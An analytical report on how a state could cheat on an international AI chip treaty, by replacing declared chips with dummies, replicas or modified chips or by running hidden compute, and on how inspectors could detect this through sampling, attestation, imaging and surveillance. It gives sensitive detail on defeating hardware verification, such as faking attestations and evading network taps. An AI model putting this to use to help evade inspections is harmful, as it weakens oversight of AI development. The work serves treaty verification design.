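# Cheating on an AI treaty: swapping declared chips or hiding undeclared compute

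## What an AI treaty would check, and two ways to cheat on it

An AI treaty here means an international agreement that limits training the most capable AI models and deploying them on a mass scale. This work runs on AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100. Most proposals for verifying such a treaty involve counting the chips, knowing where they are and checking what they do. A state could therefore cheat by interfering with the chips it has declared or by running chips it never declared.

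### Why the proposals count chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. It considers chips better for inspectors to count than electricity, data or algorithms, because chips are specialised and thousands of them need large buildings. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little physical space that a search for them would have to be very intrusive.

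*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for verification on the high price of AI chips and on their concentrated supply chain, which makes it possible to track new production. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern chip factories.

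Chip counts are an imperfect check because a small number of chips may still do harm. Baker and colleagues concede that dangerous deployment of a frontier model might not need thousands of them. They also expect violations to get easier as chips and algorithms improve, so they see verification as a way to monitor the frontier of AI for a time rather than enforce a fixed limit forever.

### The agreement assumed, and the agreements that exist

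The 2023 paper describes a hypothetical treaty that is a useful model. First, states would ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory keeps certain design features, including a unique identifier. Second, they would report each chip and its location, specifications and identifier to an international body, along with the machines that make such chips. Third, they would keep chips of data-centre quality in factories, data centres, storage or destruction facilities, or in time-limited transit between them. A declared chip or site is one that a state has reported to the international body and opened to its checks.

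Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a much stricter treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set size and forbid anyone to hold more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. The comparison between the two ways of cheating applies to any treaty with declarations, inspections and a limit that some state would like to exceed, wherever that limit is set.

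No binding agreement of this kind exists as of early December 2026. The US and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September but did not reach a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The summit produced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, whose account appears in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account does not mention a cap on computing power.

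The Council of Europe's framework convention is the one AI treaty that is binding in form, and the legal journal eucrim describes it as the first legally binding international instrument on AI. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the Council of Europe (2026) recorded the European Union's ratification on 15 May 2026. But the convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it gives no one a reason to hide chips.

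Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement is missing. The technical outlook is somewhat better. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Because there is no treaty yet, there is no record of anyone cheating on one, so any estimate of how states would cheat has to come from the design of the proposed checks and from neighbouring fields such as export control and nuclear safeguards.

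### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues reason by division. Every large-scale use of AI chips is either declared or undeclared, so a state complies if its declared uses obey the rules and it has no undeclared ones. Each half divides again, which leaves inspectors with four claims to confirm:

- The declared uses are as claimed. If a state reports that a certain training run produced a certain model, it did.
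- Those uses, accurately described, obey the rules.
- The declared clusters have no unreported uses, so the declared work accounts for the chips' time.
- No undeclared clusters exist. An undeclared cluster is a group of connected AI chips that the state has not reported, either at a separate location or in part of a known site.

Tests on models and data are needed to check whether accurately described work obeys the rules. Hardware cheating concerns the other three claims.

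A cheater will tend to falsify whichever claim inspectors are worst at checking, so Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90% of false reports about declared chips but only 30% of hidden clusters, the regime would catch a sensible cheater about 30% of the time, and raising the 90% to 99% would not help. They add that a state may accept a higher risk of discovery if the safer violation costs much more. It may also split a violation between unreported work in declared data centres and work in undeclared ones, so that neither part looks large. To counter splitting, they propose setting a lower threshold for each claim, for instance half the overall one.

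Inspectors would draw on three kinds of checks:

- Chip accounting means keeping a record of every chip from factory to destruction and comparing it with physical counts.
- Chip-level assurance tests whether an individual declared chip is genuine and unaltered. It may use attestation, a statement about the chip's identity, location or software that the chip signs with a secret key inside it.
- Facility and supply-chain monitoring covers the places where companies make, ship, house and power chips, and includes the search for undeclared sites.

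Governments can conduct that search with national technical means, the arms-control term for a state's own remote intelligence collection, such as satellites and signals interception. A treaty might also allow challenge inspections, short-notice visits to sites suspected of undeclared activity.

### Two violations and the ways to commit them

According to the appendix to Baker's 2023 paper, inspectors checking hardware would mainly look for two violations: a state keeping many advanced AI chips in undeclared locations, and a state keeping many that lack the design features the treaty requires. Baker limits the feature check to chips at known locations, since the search for undeclared chips already covers the rest. Both violations involve many chips because the system is meant to catch violations big enough to matter, which a few stray chips would not be.

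Running undeclared compute corresponds to the undeclared-locations violation. The chips can come from three sources. The first is unreported old stock, which a state had before the treaty and left out of its first declaration. The second is diversion, which means moving chips from a declared or lawful destination to an undeclared one. Baker considers diversion from data centres and stores, in transit, and at the end of a chip's life, when an operator could falsely report its destruction. The third is secret production, in which a state conceals part of a declared factory's output or builds a secret factory.

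Baker argues that watching factories and declared sites is enough, because a chip at an undeclared location was either made in secret or made openly, and if it was made openly, it must have left a declared location at some point. This holds only if the first declaration was complete, and that declaration may well miss chips that already exist when a treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues therefore make finding existing chips an early task of their coalition, using intelligence work, supply-chain records, mandatory reporting and data on power consumption.

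Substitution is the other route. It means putting another object in the place of a declared chip, or altering the declared chip so that it no longer does what inspectors rely on. There are three variants:

- A dummy is a non-working object that looks like a declared chip or server.
- A working replica is a functioning chip that passes as a declared one but lacks its agreed features.
- A modified chip is a genuine declared chip altered so that its reports or limits can no longer be relied on.

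Replicas and modified chips at declared sites are clear cases of missing features. Dummies are harder to classify because they sit at a declared site, where inspectors would find them by examining the hardware, but they cover up a violation happening somewhere else. To detect diversion, Baker suggests that inspectors choose identifiers at random and ask the operator to produce the matching chips. A dummy is meant to pass that check in place of a diverted chip.

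How much a modified chip helps a cheater depends on how much inspectors trust chips. Of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, only one relies on security features inside the chip. Two use outside devices: taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A chip that sends false reports still draws power and exchanges data with other chips, so a modification that defeats the on-chip layer could still be detected by the other layers. However, Baker and colleagues expect both the on-chip and the outside-device layers to remain vulnerable until research makes substantial progress.

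### What happens to 1,000 chips

Suppose a state has 1,000 declared chips at one site, all identical and working. The table shows how many working chips there are under each arrangement, and how many of them are free of effective inspection if nobody notices the cheating.

| Arrangement | Working chips at the declared site | Working chips at an undeclared site | Working chips free of inspection |
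|---|---|---|---|
| Honest compliance | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 dummies; real chips in storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 dummies; real chips run elsewhere | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 modified chips | 1,000 | 0 | up to 1,000 |
| 1,000 working replicas; real chips run elsewhere | 1,000 | 1,000 | up to 2,000 |
| Declared chips untouched; 1,000 others run elsewhere | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Installing dummies gains the state nothing until the real chips start work at an undeclared site. Until then, it has paid for 1,000 fakes, risked discovery and lost the use of its chips. Even once the chips are running again, the state has no more computing power than before. It has moved 1,000 chips out of the inspectors' sight and given up the legitimate work they used to do. The declared site must now report less work or invent some. Either can be a clue, and inspectors who check that declared uses really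 took place may notice invented work.

A state can cheat by modifying declared chips and leaving them in place. It needs no second building or new power supply, and a count of the chips will be correct because they are all present. It does need an alteration that survives examination and a way to pass prohibited work off as permitted work.

Working replicas look best in the table, but they require 1,000 extra chips that inspectors do not know about. A state that can get those chips could run them at an undeclared site and leave its declared chips alone, as in the last row. Replicas make sense mainly where a second site is hard to hide, since they can use the declared site's power and buildings.

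A state that replaces declared chips with dummies and moves the real ones to a hidden cluster runs the risks of both methods. If inspectors have a 30% chance of spotting the dummies and an independent 20% chance of finding the cluster, the chance that at least one check succeeds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. If the state filled the cluster with old stock instead, it would face the 20% risk, along with any chance that old sales records reveal the stock. The diverted chips may also need technical work. Baker and colleagues discuss chips with built-in locks that block prohibited uses, and the state would have to defeat such locks before the chips were useful to it.

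A forecast of whether substitution or hidden compute is likelier would count the same chips on both sides whenever a cheater replaced declared chips with dummies and used the real ones in secret. It is clearer to compare three options: modifying declared chips in place, using undeclared chips while leaving the declared stock intact, and combining substitution with hidden compute.

### Three measures for comparing the routes

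Cost per usable chip is everything a state spends on a cheating route, including buildings, power, fakes and failures, divided by the number of chips that end up doing prohibited work. If a state alters 1,000 chips and ruins 200, the total cost is divided by the remaining 800. Scher and colleagues put the cost of the hardware alone at about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each.

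The chance of detection must be measured over time, because a hidden cluster or an altered chip must stay hidden for as long as it is in use. If the chance of discovery is 5% each month, independent of earlier months, the cumulative chance is 46% after one year and 71% after two. Real cases will be less regular, because a well-hidden site may survive repeated searches for the same reasons each time, and a single defector can reveal it in a day.

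How useful the gained compute is depends on how much prohibited work a state can do before discovery, compared with how much it needs to do. In 2023, Baker assumed that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and noted that Google had trained its PaLM language model on about 6,000 chips over two months. Running 1,000 chips for a year would provide as many chip-months as PaLM's training used, but only a tenth of Baker's lower figure. A state that expected discovery after six months could count on only half that amount. Frontier development has also grown since 2023, and by early 2025 its scale was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Baker and colleagues.

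## What it takes to replace or modify declared chips

A competent workshop could build a dummy to replace a declared AI chip, though a convincing working replica of an advanced chip would be about as hard to make as the chip itself. The difficulty of modifying declared chips is less clear, because it depends on whether the cheater must alter them one at a time or can exploit a weakness they all share.

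The table separates fixed costs, paid once, from per-chip costs. Nobody publishes prices for dummies or secret alterations, so the figures in those rows are assumptions chosen to show how costs change with scale. The replica rows combine guesses about design costs with a manufacturing cost of $6,400 for Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, which also gives a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000 for the chip.

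| Variant | Fixed cost | Cost per chip | Total for 100 (average) | Total for 10,000 (average) | Total for 100,000 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | $0.2m | $500 | $0.25m ($2,500) | $5.2m ($520) | $50m ($502) |
| Working replica, newly designed | $500m | $6,400 | $501m ($5m) | $564m ($56,400) | $1.14bn ($11,400) |
| Working replica, altered from the original design | $30m | $6,400 | $31m ($306,000) | $94m ($9,400) | $670m ($6,700) |
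| Chips modified one by one, 10% ruined | $5m | $3,900 | $5.4m ($60,000) | $44m ($4,900) | $395m ($4,400) |
| Chips modified through a shared weakness | $10m | $50 | $10m ($100,000) | $10.5m ($1,050) | $15m ($150) |

The averages for chips modified one by one include only the chips that survive the modification. No row accounts for a hidden site, the legitimate work a state gives up, or the consequences of getting caught.

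### Dummies

Making a dummy chip requires casings, circuit boards, heat sinks, labels and a few people who can make them look right, but no chip factory or secret keys. At $500, a dummy would cost less than 2% of the price of the $35,000 chip it replaces. Even at four times that cost, money would not be the obstacle. The declared work lost by removing the real chip would soon be worth more than the dummy.

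Time on site is a more serious requirement. Servers commonly hold eight chips of this class, so 100 chips fill 13 servers and 100,000 fill 12,500. A crew that swapped 20 servers a day would finish 100 chips in a day, but would need about nine weeks for 10,000 and more than 20 months for 100,000. A bigger crew would be faster, but more people would know about the swap. Inspectors may also restrict access. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes continuous monitoring of who enters a data centre and which devices they handle there. Under that monitoring, installing fake chips would be harder than making them.

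How good a dummy has to be depends on the inspection. A printed serial number is easy to copy. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs as a cheap alternative, which works because a random pattern of glitter is hard to reproduce. If inspectors switch the hardware on and have it run a computation, a dummy fails.

Dummy hardware is mainly a threat to chip counts and visual checks, which an early treaty might depend on. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say states could immediately begin visits to count chips and set up cameras, whereas remote location reports would probably need chips with better security. Dummies have already featured in allegations in a smuggling case involving Supermicro servers.

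### Working replicas

A working replica needs a design, a set of masks (the stencils that print circuits onto silicon), a factory, memory, packaging and an identity that passes for the original's.

Design is the largest fixed cost and the hardest to estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive put the company's spending on its modern GPU architectures and designs above $10 billion. Someone copying a chip would not have to repeat most of that spending, since they would have a finished product to imitate. The $500 million in the table is the amount that a Live in the Future blog post, *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs*, assumes for a custom AI chip. That assumption is a weak basis for estimating the cost of a copy, and imitating someone else's chip closely enough to fool an inspector may well be harder than designing an original one.

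A government that controls the original designer would pay far less. It could reuse the design, leave out the feature that the treaty requires and order new masks. The $30 million in the table is an order-of-magnitude guess, because foundries do not publish mask prices. This cheaper method is the main concern in a treaty between the United States and China, because each side would check some chips that the other had designed or made.

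A change to a chip's masks would be difficult to keep secret. Baker and colleagues interviewed someone with experience in hardware manufacturing, who said that many people in a company would normally know about such a change. Software enforces the approval process, several layers of staff sign off, and the company tests the resulting chips for anomalies.

Memory and packaging make up most of the cost of a chip. Of the B200's $6,400 cost, high-bandwidth memory accounts for $2,900, the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor for $1,100, and the processor silicon for $900. Failed packages add roughly another $1,000, because a failure also destroys the memory and silicon inside. Epoch AI assumes that 65% to 95% of packages work. A newcomer that succeeded half the time would lose about $3,800 in memory and silicon for every good chip.

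Making replicas in small batches costs more than buying genuine B200s at $35,000 each. A newly designed replica breaks even at about 17,500 chips, and one altered from the original design breaks even at about 1,050.

A registry that communicates with chips over the internet would most likely need each chip to hold a private key, according to Harack and colleagues. Nvidia's H100 already has one built into its hardware. A replica without the right key could look perfect and still fail to sign as the chip it replaced. The cheater would need the original's key, or help from whoever issues the keys and maintains the registry. However, Harack and colleagues see serious open questions about how secure such keys are.

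If a state managed all this, the replica would be hard to detect by inspecting it. Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip, and no way to prove that two such chips are identical. Cankaya cites researchers who demonstrated malicious hardware changes that left a chip's layout unchanged. A replica is therefore easiest to detect during its design and manufacture.

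### Replicas use the same factories as hidden chips

Making a replica uses processor silicon, memory and packaging capacity, as does making an undeclared chip of the same type. Epoch AI's B200 estimate assumes that a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips, costs $17,000. At $900 of silicon per B200, one wafer is enough for about 19 B200s, so 100,000 replicas would take about 5,300 wafers before packaging losses.

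An order for 100,000 replicas would be small by world standards. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC shipped about 576,000 wafers from the B200's process family in the last quarter of 2025, and the replicas would need about 1% of that. Their memory would cost about $290 million, less than 1% of a market worth $35 billion in 2025. Packaging capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI's sources put the capacity of TSMC's main packaging process at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected it to reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026.

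However, one company, TSMC, controls most of this capacity. Epoch AI puts its share of the relevant wafer capacity at around 90%, so inspectors would know where to look. A state that could not use TSMC would have to divide a much smaller supply between honest production, replicas and hidden chips. Harack and colleagues note that money and skilled people a country commits to known factories are not available for secret ones. Inspectors could also watch the memory supply, which matters to both kinds of cheating. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

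A state that can make 10,000 extra chips without anyone noticing could run them at an undeclared site. It could avoid needing that site by installing the new chips as replicas of declared chips and putting the originals in storage, but it would still have at most 10,000 chips doing prohibited work, and it would have to pay extra to copy the originals' identities.

A replica is worth making only if the declared identity is valuable. The identity may be valuable where a second site is hard to hide, and it might also get a chip into a cluster that excludes unidentified chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliant chips could require a certificate from the other chips in their cluster, to stop a cheater from mixing in chips that keep no records.

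Even a few replicas could matter if one altered device is enough to bypass the protection of a larger system. Harack and colleagues warn that, in that case, inspecting finished chips cannot remove the danger. A hundred replicas at $306,000 each would be a very expensive way to buy computing power, but a state might accept that price to gain access to a protected cluster.

### Modified chips

A state can modify chips it already owns without a factory, but it needs specialists in hardware security, spare chips to practise on and, for physical changes, time to work on every chip.

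The table's row for one-by-one modification assumes $5 million of research, $400 of skilled labour per chip and a failure rate of 10%. Ruining one $35,000 chip in ten adds $3,500 per chip in the batch, far more than the labour. At four hours per chip, modifying 100 chips would take one technician ten weeks. Modifying 100,000 would take about 200 person-years and leave the operator with 10,000 dead chips to explain.

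A cheater who exploits a weakness in shared software or in the design would pay to find it only once and could then use it on every chip. At 100,000 chips, that would make modification the cheapest variant per chip, cheaper even than dummies.

Such weaknesses are common enough to take seriously. Researchers with physical access to commercial processors have extracted the secret keys the processors use for attestation. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features mixed at best and point to several cases in which individuals on low budgets bypassed leading companies' protections. They also cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. The $10 million in the table may therefore be too high for a state with a good security agency. However, some products have improved, and Baker and colleagues give the iPhone as an example.

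A cheater can usually exploit a flaw in a chip's hardware for longer than one in its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The manufacturer can often repair firmware but usually cannot repair hardware after production. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion by Baker and colleagues' calculation, so a treaty body might have to tolerate a known hardware flaw for years.

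That makes it important for inspectors to be able to tell when someone has tampered with a chip. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that treaty hardware should aim for tamper evidence rather than absolute tamper resistance. A cheater would then have to hide the alteration as well as make it work, which is harder for a physical change than for a software change.

### Why the inspectors' methods decide what modification is worth

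If a state modifies 10,000 chips to send false reports, and inspectors rely on those reports, the state can use up to 10,000 chips for prohibited work.

If inspectors rely on power meters and network taps, the false reports achieve much less. Baker and colleagues describe signs inspectors would look for, such as declared work that seems to run unnecessarily slowly or chips that use more power than the declared work requires. If the measurements were accurate to within 5%, the state could hide roughly 500 chips' worth of work without modifying anything.

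Cankaya takes this approach furthest. In his design, taps on the network links produce hashes, short codes that identify the data without revealing it. Inspectors later select some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data inside a sealed environment, where each side's own computers repeat the calculation and check the result. Each side treats any processor it did not make as untrusted, even after an inspection, so corrupting one would achieve little. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy.

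This is still a working draft, and it depends on physical security to stop anyone from running a cable around the taps. Baker and colleagues add that taps are useful only if the data is unencrypted or the inspectors' equipment has the key. Tapping every link between chips would also mean redesigning proprietary hardware, while taps placed further away capture less. Modifying chips may still be useful to a cheater if it helps exploit these gaps.

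If a treaty relies on external monitoring devices instead of locks built into the chip, cheaters have less to gain from modifying chips, but every diverted chip is easier to use. External devices monitor only the hardware they are attached to, so a chip taken out of the building runs normally elsewhere.

In the early years of a treaty, dummies look like the more likely form of substitution, because inspectors may not yet be able to trust chips' own reports and would then have to count hardware and measure it from outside. Ansari rates on-chip metering, in which a chip counts its own operations, as still requiring research and development. He cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms of this kind, which would then take four more years to spread widely enough. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but they are accessible through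 firmware and their designers meant them for debugging. Modifying chips would become more attractive if treaties later came to depend on the chips' reports.

### Declaring a strong chip as a weak one

A state could also put a powerful chip in a declared server and register it as a weaker model. If it declared 10,000 chips at one H100e each and each delivered two, it would have 10,000 undeclared H100e inside declared buildings. The deception could also hide a breach of a size limit, such as the 16 H100e in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A group of 32 chips registered at half an H100e each would just fit within that limit, even if its true capacity was twice as large.

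Publishing false specifications requires no stolen keys and no work on individual chips after manufacture, but the designer must be willing to lie and its engineers must keep quiet. The state must still obtain the stronger chips, which use advanced silicon and memory that could have gone into a hidden cluster. The lie would be hard to sustain for a chip on open sale, because customers measure the performance of what they buy, so the method is better suited to a new chip that a state designs and uses at home.

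External monitoring is more vulnerable to chips that run faster than declared than to false reports from chips. To judge whether declared work accounts for a chip's time, inspectors must know how fast the chip can run. If it is twice as fast as they believe, it can finish its declared work in half the time and still seem to have been busy throughout. Baker and colleagues recognise this obstacle to counting operations and suggest two remedies. Inspectors could estimate a new chip's performance by comparing it with known ones, or they could determine its true performance by taking samples apart layer by layer and measuring the clock speed. Power readings would also help, since the extra work uses electricity, unless the state had also overstated how much power the chip needs for its declared work.

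## How inspectors would find replaced or modified chips

To find replaced or modified chips, inspectors would start with a random list of serial numbers from the register of declared chips. The operator would have to produce those chips at short notice, and inspectors would confirm that they are present and then test them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed this kind of sampling because inspectors need to find only one of the chips that took part in a prohibited training run.

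In Shavit's proposal, an inspector would first compare the chip's serial number with the one on the list to check that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. The inspector would then read the chip's logs, which would contain short codes identifying the models the chip has trained. Finally, the inspector would look for physical tampering with the logging. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks on a chip's built-in protections cause damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later examination. Inspectors could do all this in the data centre, or the operator could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

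Most of these inspection methods are still proposals. The think tank CNAS (2024) argued for a chip registry and random inspections to enforce US export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes on-site inspections as effective but costly, and best kept for high-risk exports. It suggests a cheaper method in which owners ship in randomly chosen chips for checking. Data centres already swap out failed chips, so this would add little to their work. But the method would need a chip registry, which is still only a proposal.

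If a site produces a chip that inspectors ask for, this shows that the owner still controls the chip, but not where it was the day before. If 1% of a site's chips were missing and inspectors asked for 300 at random, about three of the chips they asked for would be missing. A state with several days' notice could fetch those three from a hidden cluster. To prevent this, a treaty would need to require much shorter notice or monitors at the site's doors.

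### How many chips to check

Suppose a share *f* of the chips is bad, and the test recognises a bad chip with probability *s*. One random check then finds a bad chip with probability *fs* and fails to find one with probability 1 − *fs*. The chance that *n* checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

If 10,000 of 1,000,000 chips are bad, *f* is 0.01. With a perfect test (*s* = 1), 300 checks find at least one bad chip 95% of the time. With a test that detects one bad chip in ten (*s* = 0.1), 300 checks find at least one only 26% of the time.

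| Bad chips per 1,000,000 | Chance of success, 300 checks, *s* = 1 | Chance of success, 300 checks, *s* = 0.1 | Checks needed for 95%, *s* = 1 | Checks needed for 95%, *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 26% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 3% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.3% | 30,000 | 300,000 |

If 1% of the chips are bad, testing 300 randomly chosen chips with a test that never misses a bad one gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the site has 100,000 chips or 10 million. The quality of the test therefore matters more than the size of the site. Size matters only indirectly, because the same 10,000 bad chips are a smaller share of a larger stock and so are harder to find.

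Small substitutions are hard to catch. Even with a perfect test, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks to be confident of finding at least one of 100 replaced or modified chips in a million. Whether missing 100 chips matters depends on the treaty. A hundred H100s is six times what the draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone hold outside monitored facilities, but only 1% of the smallest violation that Baker considered serious.

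The formula also assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the cheater. That is reasonable if a test misses bad chips by chance or because an inspector rushed. But if the test cannot detect a particular modification, every chip with that modification will pass, no matter how many chips are checked. If inspectors think there is only a 10% chance that their test works against the modification, their chance of detecting it is at most 10%, whether they check 300 chips or 3,000. They would gain more from adding a different kind of test than from checking more chips.

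Shavit's calculation has the same structure. The share of bad chips is the number used in a prohibited training run divided by the operator's total, and *s* is the chance that such a chip has logged evidence of the run. If chips make a log every ten days on average and inspections are monthly, that chance is 95%. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about 24,300 checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's. They would need only 60 to have the same chance of catching a run 400 times larger, because it would use about half the operator's chips.

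The number of inspectors needed looks manageable. For 10 million advanced chips worldwide, Shavit estimated that catching training runs of 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, that would require 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had in 2021. Baker deliberately assumed a much larger world stock of 2.5 billion chips, and estimated 580,000 checks a year for violations involving 10,000 chips and 58,000 for those involving 100,000. Both estimates assume that inspectors recognise a bad chip when they examine one. If they recognised only one in ten, they would need roughly ten times as many checks.

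### What each test catches

The table ranks five tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The costs are rough assumptions and exclude the inspector's visit. If an inspector costs $300,000 a year including travel and checks 1,000 chips in that time, the visit adds $300 per chip. So once inspectors are at the rack, it makes sense to run all four non-destructive tests.

| Test | Added cost per chip | Dummy | Working replica | Modified chip |
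|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label check | Under $10 | Catches only poor copies | Catches only poor copies | Misses |
| Power-on | About $20 | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Timed workload | About $50 | Catches | Catches if too slow | Catches if the change slows it |
| Cryptographic challenge | About $50, including the key registry | Catches | Catches if it lacks the original's key | Catches some firmware changes |
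| Destructive imaging | $35,000 for the chip, plus laboratory work | Catches | Catches visible design differences | Catches some changes to circuits |

Disruption may cost more than labour. Baker assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. At $2 per chip per hour, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, each check would cost $4,800, and 300 checks would cost $1.4 million. At a site with a million chips, those 300 checks would use up the equivalent of 43 minutes of the whole site's work.

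Dummies were reportedly used in a real inspection in 2025. Running a timed workload is a stronger test than switching a chip on, because it shows that the chip can do arithmetic at the declared speed. It is much less useful for catching a strong chip that a state has registered as a weak one, because the test shows only the chip's minimum speed, and the state could slow the chip down during the test.

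Inspectors can send a chip a cryptographic challenge to request an attestation, which can cover its firmware. The challenge includes a new random number so that an old answer will not pass. However, Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might hide its own alterations, in which case inspectors may have to take apart and scan the memory that stores it. An operator might also run approved firmware only on inspection day. Randomly timed challenges that require a quick answer would help with that, but they may be impossible in a data centre that keeps its chips off outside networks for security.

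Fingerprinting, a newer method, identifies a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes measuring every chip before sale and challenging it later. A server would check the chip's answer and how long it took to arrive. The response time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

The evidence on fingerprints is promising but limited. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports tests on two recent Nvidia chips whose fingerprints barely changed under heavy load, with a correlation above 0.999 between repeated measurements. But the two chips were different products, so the tests do not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model, as an inspector would need to do. The paper relies on earlier research for that claim. Even a perfect fingerprint would reveal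 only replacements made after registration, because a chip altered by its maker before registration would match its own record.

Inspectors would also look for physical signs of tampering. Scher and Thiergart rate this check as easy if the chips were built to be tamper-evident, so existing chips could be harder to check. They also suggest comparing a data centre's power use with what its declared chips should draw. This comparison would immediately expose a building full of dummy chips, but 10,000 dummies among a million chips would lower power use by only 1%, which could easily be within measurement error.

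### Imaging chips against their design

Imaging is the only test in the table that examines the circuits themselves. A laboratory grinds and etches the chip, photographs it with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the design. This destroys the chip. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, note that the non-destructive alternatives either lack the resolution or need X-rays from a particle accelerator.

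The best evidence on how well imaging works comes from *Red team vs. blue team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022), which reports a blind test on real chips. The team had the design files for chips from four generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips). They could not alter the finished chips, so Moos made small changes to the design files so that they no longer matched the chips. The rest of the team then searched for the mismatches without knowing what the changes were or where he had made them.

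Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that researchers found 37 of 40 changes made to chips. They caught every change in the three older chip generations and missed three in the 28-nanometre generation. They also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, the small blocks of circuitry that carry out logical operations.

These results are encouraging but hard to extend to AI chips. Nvidia's H100 is far larger than the 28-nanometre chip that caused the misses, and several generations newer. At the study's rate of one false flag per 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false flags for people to check.

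Better microscopes would solve only part of the problem. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images and found that some cells with different functions look the same, most often at 28 nanometres. Their improved method caught every change in the original test, but when they simulated swaps between the most similar cells, it missed nearly all of those between cells that looked identical. They suggest that designers of high-security chips avoid such cells, which would have little effect on size or speed. That could work for future treaty chips but not for the millions already in use.

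Both studies assume an honest designer and a dishonest factory or courier. Under a treaty, the designer may be working for the cheater, so a perfect match between the chip and its design would show only that the factory followed the design. Baker and colleagues therefore say that inspectors would also have to check the design for hidden functions.

Taking a chip apart layer by layer is also slow, because modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest taking many copies apart at once, each down to a different layer. Doing this with 100 copies would destroy $3.5 million worth of chips. Inspectors could save money by scanning only the chip's security module, but they would need to confirm that the module controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy.

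Because imaging is expensive, it suits some violations much better than others. If a factory has changed the masks for a whole batch, every chip in the batch is bad, and one good set of images may be enough to detect the change. If someone has altered 1% of the chips individually, a random sample of 30 has only a 26% chance of including a bad one, even if the imaging is perfect. Imaging that sample is no more likely to find a bad chip than the weak test on 300 chips, and it destroys about $1 million worth of hardware.

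### Watching for the swap

Cameras and exit checks are meant to catch a swap as it happens, since tests on the chips may miss it. Replacing 10,000 chips with dummies would mean moving 1,250 eight-chip servers out of the building and the same number of fakes in. Baker's hypothetical system has video surveillance in data centres, storage sites and transit vehicles. During an inspection, inspectors would also examine anything leaving the site or leaving a room they had not yet checked. Sites would have to keep chips for a minimum period after delivery, so that an operator could not always claim to have just shipped the chips inspectors had chosen to check.

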